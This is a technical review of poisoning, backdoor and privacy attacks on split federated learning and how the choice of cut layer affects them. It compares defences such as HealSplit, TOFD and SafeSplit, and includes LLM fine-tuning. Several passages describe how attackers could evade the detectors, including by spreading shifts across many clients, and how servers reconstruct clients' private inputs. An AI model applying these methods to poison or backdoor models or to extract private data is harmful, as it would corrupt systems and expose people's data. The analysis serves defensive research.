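Zahir-Ismail and Shukla give one accuracy for each setting and report no repeated runs. The test sets are large, so the choice of test examples should add only about half a percentage point of error to a comparison. Variation between training runs is harder to estimate, and it could be large when malicious clients make up 40% of a small group.

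If the five heartbeat clients have similar data and two of them give every example the same label, each kind of heartbeat has its true label three times for every two times it has the false one. A network that learned the more frequent label would still be right, but the margin is narrow, and a small change in training could make it misclassify a whole class. The heartbeat network largely failed in this way. Under attack, it recognised 97% or 98% of the examples in one class, but only about a tenth of the examples it assigned to that class belonged there.

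This explains the largest gap less well. With one malicious client, true labels outnumber false ones by four to one, yet untargeted flipping lowered accuracy by 1.88 points at one cut and 13.89 at the other. The distance-based attack had a similar gap, with drops of 0.88 and 9.12 points. If the two attacks used the same malicious client, starting parameters and division of the data, a single unlucky setup could have produced both gaps.

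The same problem makes the agreement among the twelve comparisons weaker evidence. If the cut had no effect, twelve independent comparisons would all favour one particular cut only once in 4,096 times. But if all the runs on one dataset at one cut share a setup, there are only two independent comparisons, and both would favour the same cut, whichever it was, half the time.

Small departures from the equivalence conditions, like those in Thapa and colleagues' pseudocode, could also make results depend on the cut. Without any attack, Dachille and colleagues measured averaged-server accuracy on IID CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, at 50.3% for the second of four cuts and 46.6% for the deepest. This 3.7-point gap is almost as large as the 3.9-point gap between the two MNIST cuts under untargeted flipping. They suggest that software details may cause such variations.

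The attackers may not have flipped the same labels at both cuts. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla let them try different source classes and choose based on how well the attack worked. If the attackers chose different classes at the two cuts, the comparison would mix the effect of the cut with the effect of the labels.

### Class results that contradict the accuracies

The published numbers have a more basic problem. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's 2023 preprint, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, reports the same overall accuracies as the 2025 version but gives the recall for each class in tables instead of charts. Overall accuracy is the average of these recalls, weighted by the number of test examples in each class, so the recalls and accuracies can be checked against each other.

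For untargeted flipping on MNIST, each of the ten digits has the same recall at both cuts. The next table gives the accuracy these recalls imply for the standard MNIST test set. Rounding in the recalls could change each accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

| MNIST attack | Reported accuracy, shallower and deeper cut | Accuracy implied by recalls, shallower and deeper cut |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 89.86% and 86.06% | 83.9% and 83.9% |
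| Targeted | 91.35% and 90.58% | 91.1% and 91.1% |
| Distance-based | 90.77% and 88.56% | 88.5% and 88.3% |

The preprint doesn't state the percentage of malicious clients for the recall tables, but the targeted-attack results fit only the 40% setting. Judging by the recalls, there is almost no difference between the cuts for any of the three attacks.

The recalls and accuracies reported for the heartbeat data conflict too. Under untargeted flipping, the recalls for the five classes were 15%, 10%, 5%, 97% and 55% at the shallower cut and 14%, 6%, 1%, 98% and 58% at the deeper one. No class's recall fell by more than 4 points, so overall accuracy can't have fallen by more than about 5 points, even allowing for rounding, but the reported accuracies differ by 7.4 points.

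The matching MNIST recalls at the two cuts are more likely a copying error than evidence that the cut makes no difference. The same tables give different precision at the two cuts (the percentage of the images assigned to a digit that really show it). For the digit 5, it is 91% at one cut and 98% at the other. Two networks that differ in this way are unlikely to have the same recall for every digit. With or without a copying error, the gap between the cuts is too uncertain to support an explanation based on how much room the attacker has.

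### An experiment that would decide

The equivalence is exact for the averaged server, so the first test needs no statistics. An experimenter would train the same network at several cuts and under FedAvg, using plain gradient descent and plain averaging, with the same starting parameters, batches, malicious clients and false labels. After one round, the parameters should agree across all these runs except for tiny rounding errors. If they don't, the code violates a condition of the equivalence, and the experimenter can look for the layer where the difference begins. Comparing only final accuracies would be less informative, because rounding errors can grow over many rounds until equivalent runs look like runs with different random seeds.

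A fixed rule for flipping labels would keep the attack the same at every cut. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) uses a suitable rule, though it tests label flipping with only one cut per dataset. Malicious clients add three to each label and start again from zero after nine, so a 4 becomes a 7 and a 9 becomes a 2.

Theory gives no exact prediction for the shared server, so the experiment would need repeated runs with different seeds, malicious clients and processing orders. Tirana and colleagues ran each of their settings at least ten times. If accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, ten runs at each cut would give the difference between two cuts a standard error of 1.3 points. That would be enough to detect a gap like the 7 points reported for heartbeats, but not the gaps of about 1 point reported for targeted flipping. If the cut mattered with a shared server but not with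 an averaged one, the cause would be how the server trains its layers rather than how many layers the attacker holds.

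## Tests of defences, and what they leave out about the cut

Robust aggregation at the fed server doesn't check smashed data or labels. HealSplit and TOFD, two defences designed for SplitFed, check the smashed data at the main server instead. Both kept accuracy high in tests on MNIST digits. Neither paper compares cuts, so the results don't show whether the defences work at the shallow cuts that Khan and colleagues recommend.

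### What each server can check

The fed server can compare the clients' parameters, and a deeper cut gives it more of them to compare. A deeper cut also shrinks the smashed data, so the main server has less data to inspect. If the main server keeps a copy of its layers for each client, it can also compare those copies, but they shrink too. In VGG11, each copy has 9.1 million parameters at the shallow cut and 4.7 million at the deep cut.

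Moving the cut also changes what the smashed data contains. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which pictures of cats and dogs share, while later layers separate the classes better. A detector that compares each sample with others of its class will therefore probably work better at a deeper cut. But a malicious client at a deeper cut controls more of the layers that produce the activations.

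Neither server can check a client's parameters against its smashed data, because each receives only one of the two. A malicious client can train honestly with the main server and still submit false parameters to the fed server.

### How HealSplit replaces suspicious activations

HealSplit looks for samples that lie close to each other but have few connections to the rest. In each round, the main server links two samples if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and gives the link the strength

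exp(−‖z_k − z_j‖² / 2σ²),

where z_k and z_j are the samples' activations and σ is a median distance between samples. A link of length σ has a strength of 0.61, and one of length 3σ has a strength of 0.01.

The server then scores every sample with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Each sample repeatedly passes its score to its neighbours and receives part of theirs. The server flags samples that score below a threshold, which is the lower of a sparse point in the distribution of scores and a fixed percentile. The percentile limits the share of samples that HealSplit can flag, even if attackers have poisoned more. Xie and Lyu don't list the percentile's value among their settings.

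The server replaces flagged activations with artificial ones from a generative adversarial network, which it trains on the activations it considers clean. One part of this network produces imitations, and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The server then uses only the imitations that a separate "student" network classifies correctly with high confidence.

Poisoned samples that escape detection could corrupt the generator, so the student learns from two "teacher" networks. One models clean data, and the other learns to recognise poisoned samples, their class and the client that sent them. In a test with altered images and false smashed data, accuracy on MNIST was 93.88% with the full method and 74.38% without the training from teachers. But the undetected samples still reach the server's layers.

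### How TOFD filters each class

TOFD uses the labels that clients send to examine each class separately. For every client and class, the main server compresses the smashed data to fewer dimensions and computes the mean and variance in each dimension. It then measures how far this distribution lies from the one it built from earlier clean data. The server treats a client as suspect if its distance exceeds the median distance by more than three standard deviations. It estimates the standard deviation by dividing the median absolute deviation by 0.6745, so that a few extreme clients cannot inflate it. If the median distance is 2.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, the limit is 2.0 + 3 × 0.2/0.6745 = 2.89.

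Honest clients with unusual data can exceed this limit, so the server gives suspects another test. It calculates how far adding the suspect's data would shift the pooled data of the trusted clients. It readmits the suspect if that shift is no larger than the largest shift that removing a single trusted client would cause.

If a client fails both tests for a class, the server discards only its most unusual samples in that class. The limit is

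Q3 + (1 + s) · IQR,

where Q3 and IQR are the upper quartile and interquartile range of the trusted samples' distances from the centre of the class. The value s runs from 0 for the class in which trusted clients agree most to 1 for the class in which they agree least. If the middle half of the trusted samples have distances between 4 and 6, the limit lies between 8 and 10. In Xie and colleagues' tests with altered images and false smashed data, this selective filter gave 85.81% accuracy, compared with 77.20% when the server discarded malicious clients entirely.

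TOFD is also meant to limit the harm from corrupted client-side models. The server trains a second network on the discarded samples, then trains the server-side model to give outputs on those samples that differ from the second network's. This step contributed little, since accuracy without it was still 84.39%.

### Accuracy under attack on MNIST

Both papers report tests with a ResNet18 in which a fifth of the clients were malicious. Xie and Lyu used 10 clients and 100 epochs, and Xie and colleagues used 100 clients and 300 epochs. The next table gives percentage accuracy on IID data, with the 10-client result before the slash and the 100-client result after it. DnC is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, which reduces the dimension of the updates before looking for outliers.

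| Defence | False parameters | Parameters and smashed data | Images and smashed data | Labels and smashed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 44.74 / 18.56 | 68.22 / 65.72 | 9.19 / 10.69 | 64.82 / 43.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 64.82 / 38.31 | 70.31 / 65.68 | 10.98 / 10.43 | 68.12 / 40.12 |
| Median | 62.90 / 89.34 | 46.64 / 74.74 | 11.45 / 75.94 | 59.86 / 76.34 |
| Krum | 15.91 / 91.83 | 76.20 / 84.29 | 70.48 / 78.90 | 70.68 / 78.45 |
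| DnC | 82.18 / 91.04 | 78.82 / 91.30 | 76.34 / 10.62 | 75.33 / 76.51 |
| HealSplit | 95.99 / 91.86 | 92.44 / 88.19 | 93.88 / 80.34 | 93.88 / 49.53 |
| TOFD | not tested / 93.95 | not tested / 93.35 | not tested / 85.81 | not tested / 83.70 |

With 100 clients, the new defences had almost no advantage against false parameters. Compared with each method's accuracy without an attack, TOFD lost 2.07 points, Krum 2.09, the median 2.97 and HealSplit 3.64. TOFD's lead was larger when attackers also falsified images or labels, and it grew with the number of attackers. On non-IID data with altered images and false smashed data, TOFD beat HealSplit by 1.3 points when 5% of the clients were malicious and by 5.3 points when 25% were.

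HealSplit did much worse in the later paper, especially against false labels. Its accuracy under label flipping alone was 96.72% with 10 clients and 67.17% with 100, where plain averaging reached 60.02%. This may be because HealSplit's links depend only on the activations, and a client that flips labels can send ordinary activations. TOFD compares samples that have the same label, so a 4 labelled as a 7 can stand out from the real 7s, and its accuracy under the same attack was 92.69%. HealSplit's high score in the original test is harder to explain.

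The results for false parameters are also puzzling. Both defences inspect smashed data, and neither paper describes a step that removes a flagged client's parameters from the fed server's average. If a client trains honestly and falsifies only its final upload, the main server has nothing to flag. In the next round, every client starts from the same corrupted layers, so their activations all change together and none stands out. Yet HealSplit lost only 1.2 points in the 10-client test, where plain averaging lost 52. Perhaps the attackers changed their parameters before producing smashed data, or the code also excluded flagged clients from the average. An operator using either defence as described would still need a robust rule at the fed server.

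### Why Krum failed in one test and succeeded in the other

Krum's accuracy under false parameters was 15.91% in one paper and 91.83% in the other, although the papers share two authors, a network, a dataset and the same proportion of attackers. The number of clients, 10 in one paper and 100 in the other, doesn't explain the difference alone. With 10 clients and 2 attackers, Krum scores each update by its distance to the six nearest others. For a malicious update, at least five of those six are honest, because there is only one other malicious update. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, at least 59 of the 78 nearest are honest, which is a slightly smaller fraction.

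A wrong setting could be responsible. Xie and Lyu list a "Krum/Trim-mean parameter" of 10. If this is the assumed number of attackers, Krum would have to compare each update with 10 − 10 − 2 = −2 others, which is impossible. Code that fell back on the single nearest neighbour would favour two identical malicious updates, because the distance between them is zero. If the parameter means 10%, Krum should have worked, but the trimmed mean would remove only one of two false values at the same end of the range.

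Too little trimming may also have affected the 100-client test, where the trimmed mean did far worse than the median. That gap is surprising because the two rules limit the attacker's shift to a similar size when set properly. Trimming 10 values at each end would leave 10 of the 20 false values in the average.

A faulty setting can't explain all of these results. In the 10-client test, Krum's accuracy rose from 15.91% to 76.20% when the attackers also falsified smashed data, so the combined attack must have used weaker or less coordinated parameters. Neither paper explains how the attackers chose their false parameters. DnC showed the reverse pattern when attackers altered images and falsified smashed data, with its accuracy falling from 76.34% with 10 clients to 10.62% with 100.

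Krum's good result is also little evidence that it would stop a capable attacker, since it failed completely against Khan and colleagues' tailored attack when Wan and colleagues tested it. Neither Xie and Lyu nor Xie and colleagues describe their parameter attacks as tailored to each rule.

### Attackers who know the defence

Both papers include an adaptive attack, in which the attackers know how the detector works. Against HealSplit, the attackers choose false smashed data whose scores resemble those of clean data. Xie and Lyu acknowledge a noticeable loss of accuracy but find that HealSplit still beats the strongest competing defences. Against TOFD, the attackers keep the shift they cause within the limit for readmitting suspects. Xie and colleagues report that TOFD also outperforms other defences on five datasets. Both papers show these results only in charts, without exact figures.

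Under TOFD's rules, the server keeps all samples from trusted clients, so such an attacker could stay within the limit and submit false smashed data without any filtering. The limit depends on the most unusual trusted client, much like the limit on MISA's false parameters, so it loosens when honest clients' data differ.

The test also checks suspects one at a time. Suppose there are 80 honest clients with equal amounts of data, and each malicious client shifts its own mean by the same distance t. Adding one malicious client shifts the pooled mean by t/81, but adding 20 shifts it by t/5, about 16 times as far. An attack that spreads its effect over many clients could therefore pass every test.

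The adaptive attacks target only the smashed-data detectors. A harder test would use attackers who behave honestly towards the main server and falsify only what they send to the fed server. These attackers wouldn't need to know the detectors' thresholds.

### An unknown client share

Xie and Lyu varied the number of clients, the proportion of attackers, the dataset and the network, but not the cut, and they don't say where it was. Xie and colleagues' list of settings doesn't include a cut either. This omission matters because the share of a ResNet18's parameters that clients hold can vary greatly with the cut. The network has one convolutional layer, four blocks of four convolutional layers and an output layer. Based on the standard layer sizes for colour images, clients would hold the following shares:

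| Clients hold everything up to | Client-side parameters | Client share |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 9,536 | 0.09% |
| First block | 157,504 | 1.4% |
| Second block | 683,072 | 6.1% |
| Third block | 2,782,784 | 24.9% |
| Fourth block | 11,176,512 | 99.95% |

Both papers list 30,000 "coordinate updates" among their settings. If this is the number of client-side parameters that an attacker changes, the client must hold more than the first convolutional layer, which has fewer than 30,000 parameters. The attacker would change 19% of the client-side model at a cut after the first block and 1% at a cut after the third. Because the attack would change the same number of parameters at every cut, repeating it at several cuts wouldn't test the prediction about client share.

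The theory in the two papers doesn't show how the cut's placement affects the defences. Xie and Lyu's theorem concerns only the variation in the server-side gradients. Xie and colleagues prove that training with TOFD converges up to an error that grows with the number of dimensions in the compressed smashed data and with how sensitive the gradients are to changes in those data. The cut's placement could affect both quantities, but the proof doesn't relate either one to it.

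### SafeSplit at three cuts

In *SafeSplit* (2025), Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues reported results for a defence at more than one cut, though for sequential split learning. They used the U-shaped arrangement, in which clients hold the last layers as well as the first. The attackers try to plant a backdoor, which makes the network give the answer they want when an input contains a trigger, such as a red rectangle, and work normally otherwise.

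After each client's turn, SafeSplit compares the latest change in the server's layers with those from recent turns. It measures the broad pattern of each change and how sharply the parameters have changed direction. If the latest change falls outside the most similar majority on either measure, the server reverts its layers to the latest version that falls inside the majority on both.

In the standard test on CIFAR-10, with 2 malicious clients out of 10, the backdoor worked on 59.3% of triggered images without a defence and on none with SafeSplit. Accuracy on ordinary images was 62.7%, compared with 69.3% without an attack or a defence. Against attackers who tried to swap two classes, SafeSplit reduced the average success rate from 22.7% to 3.8%.

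Rieger and colleagues varied the cut by leaving two, three or four of ResNet18's blocks on the server. The backdoor success rate was 0% each time. They don't say whether the other blocks were added to the clients' first layers or their last ones, which greatly affects how much of the model the clients hold.

| Blocks on the server | Client share if the others join the first layers | Client share if they join the last layers | Backdoor success with SafeSplit |
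|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0% |
| Three | 1.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Two | 6.2% | 94% | 0% |

The paper doesn't report how often the attack succeeded without the defence for the smaller server-side models, so the test can't show whether the attack became stronger as clients were given more layers. The attack's success rate was 0% in all three results with the defence, so they also can't show whether the defence came closer to failing at one cut than at another.

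Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded on 59.3% of triggered images in ResNet18, where clients held 0.1% of the parameters. The success rate was 78.0% in a small convolutional network where clients held 1%, 16.7% in GoogLeNet with 2.4%, and 76.7% in VGG11 with 31%. The rate didn't rise steadily with the clients' share of the parameters, but the four networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that share.

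In a further experiment, Rieger and colleagues let attackers train the backdoor only into the clients' last layers, which SafeSplit cannot inspect. The attack failed even without a defence. In the standard ResNet18 division, however, those last layers consist only of an output layer with 5,130 parameters. If a different cut gave clients one or two blocks as well, attackers might have enough capacity to plant a backdoor there while leaving the server's layers clean.

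SafeSplit's approach could help shared-server SplitFed, where the main server could compare the changes from successive clients and undo suspicious ones. It would miss false parameters sent to the fed server. It may also work less well than the original results suggest. Dou, Cui and colleagues (*SecureSplit*, 2026) retested it on CIFAR-10 with the same numbers of clients and attackers as the original test, and the backdoor succeeded 32% of the time.

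### SecureSplit and Pigeon-SL

SecureSplit filters activations directly. Dou and colleagues designed it for clients that hold different features of the same examples, as when one institution records a person's income and another records their loan repayments. The server compresses the activations to two dimensions, expands them again to exaggerate differences, and finds their median. It then draws a sphere around the median that contains half the samples, enlarges it, and rejects everything outside. It enlarges the sphere less when the samples vary more.

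SecureSplit reduced backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 79% without a defence to 8% against attackers who knew the filter and chose the strongest trigger that would pass it. With three malicious clients out of eight, the success rate was 14%. SplitFed's main server could run the same filter, but conditions there may be less favourable. Dou and colleagues normally poisoned 1% of the activations and reported results for rates only up to 10%, whereas a fifth of SplitFed clients could poison 20%. They also tested only one cut position per network, with either four fully connected layers or a VGG-19 network on the client side. The filter therefore worked on highly processed activations, and its performance at a shallow cut is unknown.

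*Pigeon-SL* compares trained networks instead of looking for suspicious activations. If at most N clients are malicious, the server randomly divides the clients into N + 1 groups, so at least one group contains only honest clients. Each group trains its own version of the network, and the server keeps the version with the lowest loss on a shared set of 3,000 examples. This can catch damage from false parameters, smashed data or labels, because it tests the finished network.

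The paper also tests a version of SplitFed that uses the same grouping and selection as Pigeon-SL. On MNIST it trained steadily under all three attacks tested (false labels, noisy activations and reversed gradients), but it learned more slowly than Pigeon-SL and was less accurate. On CIFAR-10 it learned very slowly. The paper doesn't test SplitFed without the defence, so these results don't show how much the selection helped. In a large system, the selection would also discard most of the clients' training. With 100 clients and up to 20 attackers, the server would form 21 groups and discard about 95% of the training in each round.

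The experiments again use only one cut per network, a deep one. If each convolutional layer is followed by the usual pooling, the clients hold about 95% of the parameters in the MNIST network and 94% in the CIFAR-10 network. Selection by loss should still work at a shallow cut, since it doesn't depend on how the activations look. But neither SplitFed server has the whole network, so clients have to run the shared examples through the early layers, and a malicious client could send false results. Pigeon-SL addresses this by having the first client in every group repeat the calculation at the start of the next round, when at least one of these first clients must be honest. These checks require more communication at a shallow cut, where each image produces more smashed data.

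## What else depends on the cut: privacy, accuracy, cost and realistic attackers

Khan and colleagues advise cutting early, which limits what a dishonest client can do but helps a dishonest server. Activations from the first layers still resemble the client's data closely enough for a server to reconstruct many of the original images. The cut also affects accuracy, the work each client does and the amount of data it sends, and the best position isn't the same for all three.

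### Reconstructing inputs from smashed data

In the one-parameter example, the client computes h = w_c·x and sends h = 2. A server that knows w_c = 1 can divide and recover the input, x = 2. With a real network, the server has to search for an image x̂ that would have produced the same activations. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, write the search as minimising

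d(f(x̂), h) + λ·R(x̂),

where f is the client-side model, d measures the distance between two sets of activations, R penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The attacker runs a guess through f and adjusts it by gradient descent until the activations match. If the client's layers have discarded detail, many images fit the same activations, so the attacker also needs to know which images are plausible. Qiu and colleagues therefore search only among images that a generative network can produce. They attack a finished model in use, not one in training.

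Their main attack requires the client-side parameters. SplitFed's main server doesn't receive these, but its operator may still be able to get them. One operator may run both servers, as in Yang and colleagues' design. The fed server also sends w_c to every participating client at the start of a round, so the main server's operator could enrol a client and obtain the exact parameters that the other clients use for their first batches.

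A server without those parameters can build a substitute. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, assume that it has public data similar to the client's. Their attack, SDAR, runs alongside ordinary training:

1. The server trains a simulator of the client-side model on the public data, holding its own layers fixed so that the simulator's output has to suit them.
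2. A second network learns to distinguish the simulator's activations from real smashed data, and the simulator learns to fool it.
3. A decoder learns to turn the simulator's activations back into images.
4. The server applies the decoder to the clients' smashed data.

The server follows the training procedure throughout, so clients have nothing to detect.

Reconstruction gets harder as the cut moves deeper. Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this in *P3SL* on a VGG16 network and CIFAR-10, using an older attack, UnSplit, which guesses the image and the client-side model together. In their example, the similarity between original and reconstruction, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.53 at the first and second of ten cut positions and 0.37 at the tenth. With the heaviest random noise added to the activations, it was 0.36 at the first position and 0.33 at the tenth, so 0.37 is probably close to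 the lowest score this measure gives in practice.

A cut that resists one attack can still leak data to another. Zhu and colleagues also found reconstruction harder at deeper cuts, but SDAR still recovered CIFAR-10 images with a mean squared error below 0.025 at the seventh level of a ResNet-20. Earlier attacks of this kind produced nothing useful at that depth. Narrower client-side models, which send fewer activations, leaked less.

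Most of these measurements come from other forms of split learning. *Communication-and-Computation Efficient Split Federated Learning* (2025) states the same trend for SplitFed, citing earlier research. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) tests reconstruction in SplitFed directly, on medical images, but at only one cut. It also trains the attacker on pairs of smashed data and original images, which a real server wouldn't normally have.

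Adding noise could let an operator keep a shallow cut without exposing the images. In Fan and colleagues' example, the heaviest noise at the first layer gave about as much protection as moving the cut to the tenth layer. But they warn that shallow cuts need more noise, which can reduce accuracy. Noise would probably also weaken defences such as TOFD, which look for unusual smashed data, because it makes honest clients' smashed data more varied.

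If clients send their labels to the server, no choice of cut layer hides them. The U-shaped arrangement keeps the labels on the client, but the SDAR attack still inferred them with over 98% accuracy.

### Forgetting in shared-server SplitFed

When clients' data are very uneven, the network partly forgets the classes of clients that a shared server processed early in a round, which gives the server's operator another reason to cut later. Tirana and colleagues studied this forgetting by training a MobileNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with cuts after layers 4, 15 and 23 of 26. In the most uneven setting, 80% of each client's images came from one class.

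They measured overall accuracy and the gap between classes, which is how far each class's accuracy falls below that of the best class, averaged over all classes. If three classes have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%, the gap is (0 + 30 + 60)/3 = 30 points. The next table gives their results with clients in random order, though order doesn't apply to the IID result.

| Training method | Data | Accuracy | Gap between classes |
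|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server, shallow cut | IID | 80% | 10 points |
| Shared server, shallow cut | 60% from one class | 66% | 23 points |
| Shared server, shallow cut | 80% from one class | 35% | 46 points |
| Averaged server | 80% from one class | 55% | 16 points |

Accuracy in the most uneven setting rose with deeper cuts, but forgetting persisted even at the deepest one. The gap between classes stayed close to its value at the shallow cut and well above the gap with the averaged server. Tirana and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, which were still on the shared server.

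Hydra, a method for reducing this forgetting, leaves the cut where it is. The server keeps several copies of the last two layers, assigns clients with similar data to the same copy, and averages the copies after each round. With the shallow cut and the same uneven data, accuracy rose from 35% to 66.5% and the gap fell to 13 points. An operator can limit forgetting this way without giving clients more of the network. Hydra doesn't defend against poisoning, though. Clients report their own label counts for the grouping, so a malicious client could lie about them. All clients also still share the layers between the cut and the copies.

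When data are spread evenly, a deeper cut can lower accuracy instead, as Dachille and colleagues found for the shared server. *TL++* (2026) reports a smaller decline for a related training method, from 91.4% to 89.7% over three cuts. The effect of depth on accuracy depends on how much the clients' data differ. When the data are very uneven, the choice of server may matter more than the cut. In the table, accuracy is 20 points lower with the shared server than with the averaged one, whether or not anyone attacks.

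### Computation and traffic

Fan and colleagues measured resource use on four Jetson Nano boards, two Raspberry Pis and a laptop. They used a form of sequential split learning, but a SplitFed client would compute the same activations. The table combines their measured sizes for VGG16 with parameter and multiplication counts calculated from the standard layer sizes.

| Cut after | Smashed data per batch | Client-side parameters | Client's share of multiplications |
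|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 33.56 MB | 1,792 | 0.4% |
| First pooling layer | 8.39 MB | 38,976 | 9% |
| Third convolution | 16.78 MB | 112,832 | 13% |
| Second pooling layer | 4.20 MB | 260,928 | 22% |

Smashed data shrink unevenly as the cut moves deeper. Pooling leaves a quarter of the data, and the next convolution doubles that amount because it has twice as many channels. Placing the cut just after a pooling layer therefore reduces traffic.

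As the cut moves deeper, the clients' share of the computation grows much faster than their share of the parameters. At the deepest cut in the table, clients hold only 0.2% of the network's about 135 million parameters but do more than a fifth of the multiplications in a forward pass. A cut that gives an attacker control of very few parameters can therefore still be demanding for a small device.

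In Fan and colleagues' example, peak power rose from 4.3 watts at the first cut to 6.3 watts at the deepest. Heat limited how deep the cut could go. A Jetson Nano in a 30°C room with its fan off could go no deeper than the second of the ten positions, while one at 20°C with its fan on could reach the tenth. A Raspberry Pi without a fan could use only the first. The effect on total energy is less clear. Fan and colleagues write that it rises with depth, but in their example it fell from 903 to 633 kilojoules, presumably because the device spends less energy on communication.

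These limits led Fan and colleagues to let each client choose its own cut, which complicates robust aggregation. Their server fills in the current global values for layers a client doesn't hold, then averages. Suppose it used the median instead, and every device took the deepest cut its temperature allowed in their warmer test setting. Only three of the seven clients would hold the layers beyond the fourth position. The other four would contribute the unchanged global value, so the median would never update those layers. A plain average would update them, but only with changes from those three clients, and a malicious client could join them by choosing a deep cut.

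In SplitFed, a client also uploads its parameters once per round, so the cut that needs the least communication depends on how much data the client has. The next table shows how many values a VGG11 client uploads in a round with one local epoch, based on the sizes in the earlier sections. The downloads are about as large.

| VGG11 | Client with 500 images | Client with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
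| Shallow cut | 4.2 million | 410 million |
| Middle cut | 3.0 million | 206 million |
| Deep cut | 5.5 million | 107 million |
| FedAvg | 9.2 million | 9.2 million |

A phone with a few hundred pictures would send the least data with the middle cut, where Khan and colleagues' attack already did most of its damage. A hospital with 50,000 scans would send far less data with FedAvg than with any form of SplitFed, but FedAvg requires its computers to train the whole network, so SplitFed makes the most sense for clients that can't do that.

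### Fine-tuning language models

SplitFed can also adapt a large language model to private text. The model consists of similar units called transformer blocks, and the cut falls between two of them. According to Liu and colleagues, clients typically hold a small part at the front, and sometimes the last layers as well, with their graphics memory limiting how much they can hold. Many systems freeze the original parameters and train adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product modifies a frozen weight matrix. The fed server then averages the adapters.

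If every block of a transformer has an adapter of the same size, the clients' share of the trainable parameters grows in proportion to the depth of the cut. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, clients would hold 3% of these parameters with a cut after the first block and 97% with a cut after the thirty-first. Every block outputs the same number of activations, so a deeper cut doesn't reduce the amount of smashed data.

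Ramesh, Murugaiyan and Dass (2026), in *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs*, tested different cut positions in Llama-3-8B and three sizes of GPT-2, using a shared server and uneven data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 59.5% with the cut after the first block, 50.0% with it after the thirty-first, and 42.0% when clients held the whole model. Accuracy stayed roughly level until about block 19 and then declined. Tirana and colleagues found that depth had the opposite effect.

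Part of the reason may be that averaging the two adapter matrices separately across clients gives the wrong product. If one client has the values 1 and 1 and another has 3 and 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average to 5. The averaged values are 2 and 2, and their product is 4. A deeper cut applies this error to more blocks. But a method that averages the products instead still fell from 60.0% to 52.1%, so this error can't fully explain the drop.

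Ramesh and colleagues' measurements don't quite support their argument that a long server-side model absorbs the errors from averaging. They added random noise at three deep cuts in GPT-2 and compared its size at the end of the network with its size at the cut. In the smallest model, the noise grew by a factor of 1.23 from the deepest cut and 1.89 from the shallowest, where it passed through more server layers. Those layers weren't being trained, so any absorption must come from training. The result also suggests that false smashed data wouldn't simply fade as they pass through the server, although an attacker's changes would differ from random noise.

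A deep cut is also better for privacy. When the cut was in the first 40% of the network, Ramesh and colleagues could recover nearly all of the input text from the activations. Recovery fell sharply only when the cut was beyond about 80%, and reached zero beyond 90%. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy starts to decline well before that point, so no cut gives both good accuracy and good privacy.

Even the deepest cut protects the text only if the labels stay with the client. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. A server that receives the labels to compute the loss already has the text. The U-shaped arrangement avoids sending the labels but doubles the communication.

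Ramesh and colleagues also argue that deep cuts increase speed, because a shared server handles clients one at a time. With K clients and a server s times as fast as each client, moving layers to the clients helps until they hold a fraction

K/(K + s)

of the network. For ten clients and a server no faster than one of them, this is 91%. If the server is 100 times as fast, it is 9%, and a deeper cut slows training down. The usual reason for splitting a model is that the clients are weak, which is the case where a shallow cut is faster.

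None of this measures poisoning. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mark the attacks designed for or tested on language models, and none of the label-flipping or smashed-data poisoning attacks is marked. The survey therefore offers no evidence on how the cut affects poisoning in language models.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

In the main SplitFed poisoning experiments, about a fifth of the clients were malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that production federated systems face far smaller fractions of malicious clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* raised a similar objection in 2026.

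The argument is strong for phones. In a network of a million, an attacker would need 200,000 devices to reach 20%, and 20,000 to reach the 2% at which Khan and colleagues first saw accuracy fall. Suppose the attacker controls 1,000 phones, or 0.1%, and the server picks 100 at random each round. At least one malicious phone then takes part in about one round in ten, and two or more in only about one in 200. Each phone is chosen once in 10,000 rounds on average, which leaves little opportunity for attacks such as MISA that learn from earlier rounds.

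The argument that attackers control few clients is much weaker for hospitals. If five hospitals train a model together and an intruder takes over one of them, 20% of the clients are malicious. Contracts and known identities make deliberate sabotage less likely, but they don't rule out a compromised computer. Robust aggregation also has fewer updates to compare. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values keeps only three of five, and patients may differ enough between hospitals to make an honest update look like an outlier.

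SplitFed probably suits a group of hospitals better than a network of phones, because a SplitFed client has to stay connected and exchange activations and gradients for every batch, while a FedAvg client can train offline and upload once per round. A fifth of SplitFed clients could therefore conceivably be malicious, but a setup with 20 coordinated attackers among 100 clients resembles neither a small consortium nor a phone network. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's test with one malicious client out of five and Xie and Lyu's with two out of ten are closer to a consortium, but neither isolates the effect of the cut on parameter poisoning.

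In all these experiments, the researchers created the malicious clients themselves. The results show what an attacker could do under the chosen conditions, but not how often anyone would try. The privacy risk from the server does not depend on how many clients are malicious, because the server receives every client's smashed data in every round. A consortium that trusts its members more than its server operator could have a stronger reason to choose a deeper cut for privacy than a shallow one to limit poisoning.

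### Effects of shallow, middle and deep cuts

| Effect | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from false client-side parameters | Lowest | Much higher | Highest in SplitFed | Moderate: same trend in several networks, few repeated runs |
| Damage from false smashed data alone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None that isolates the cut |
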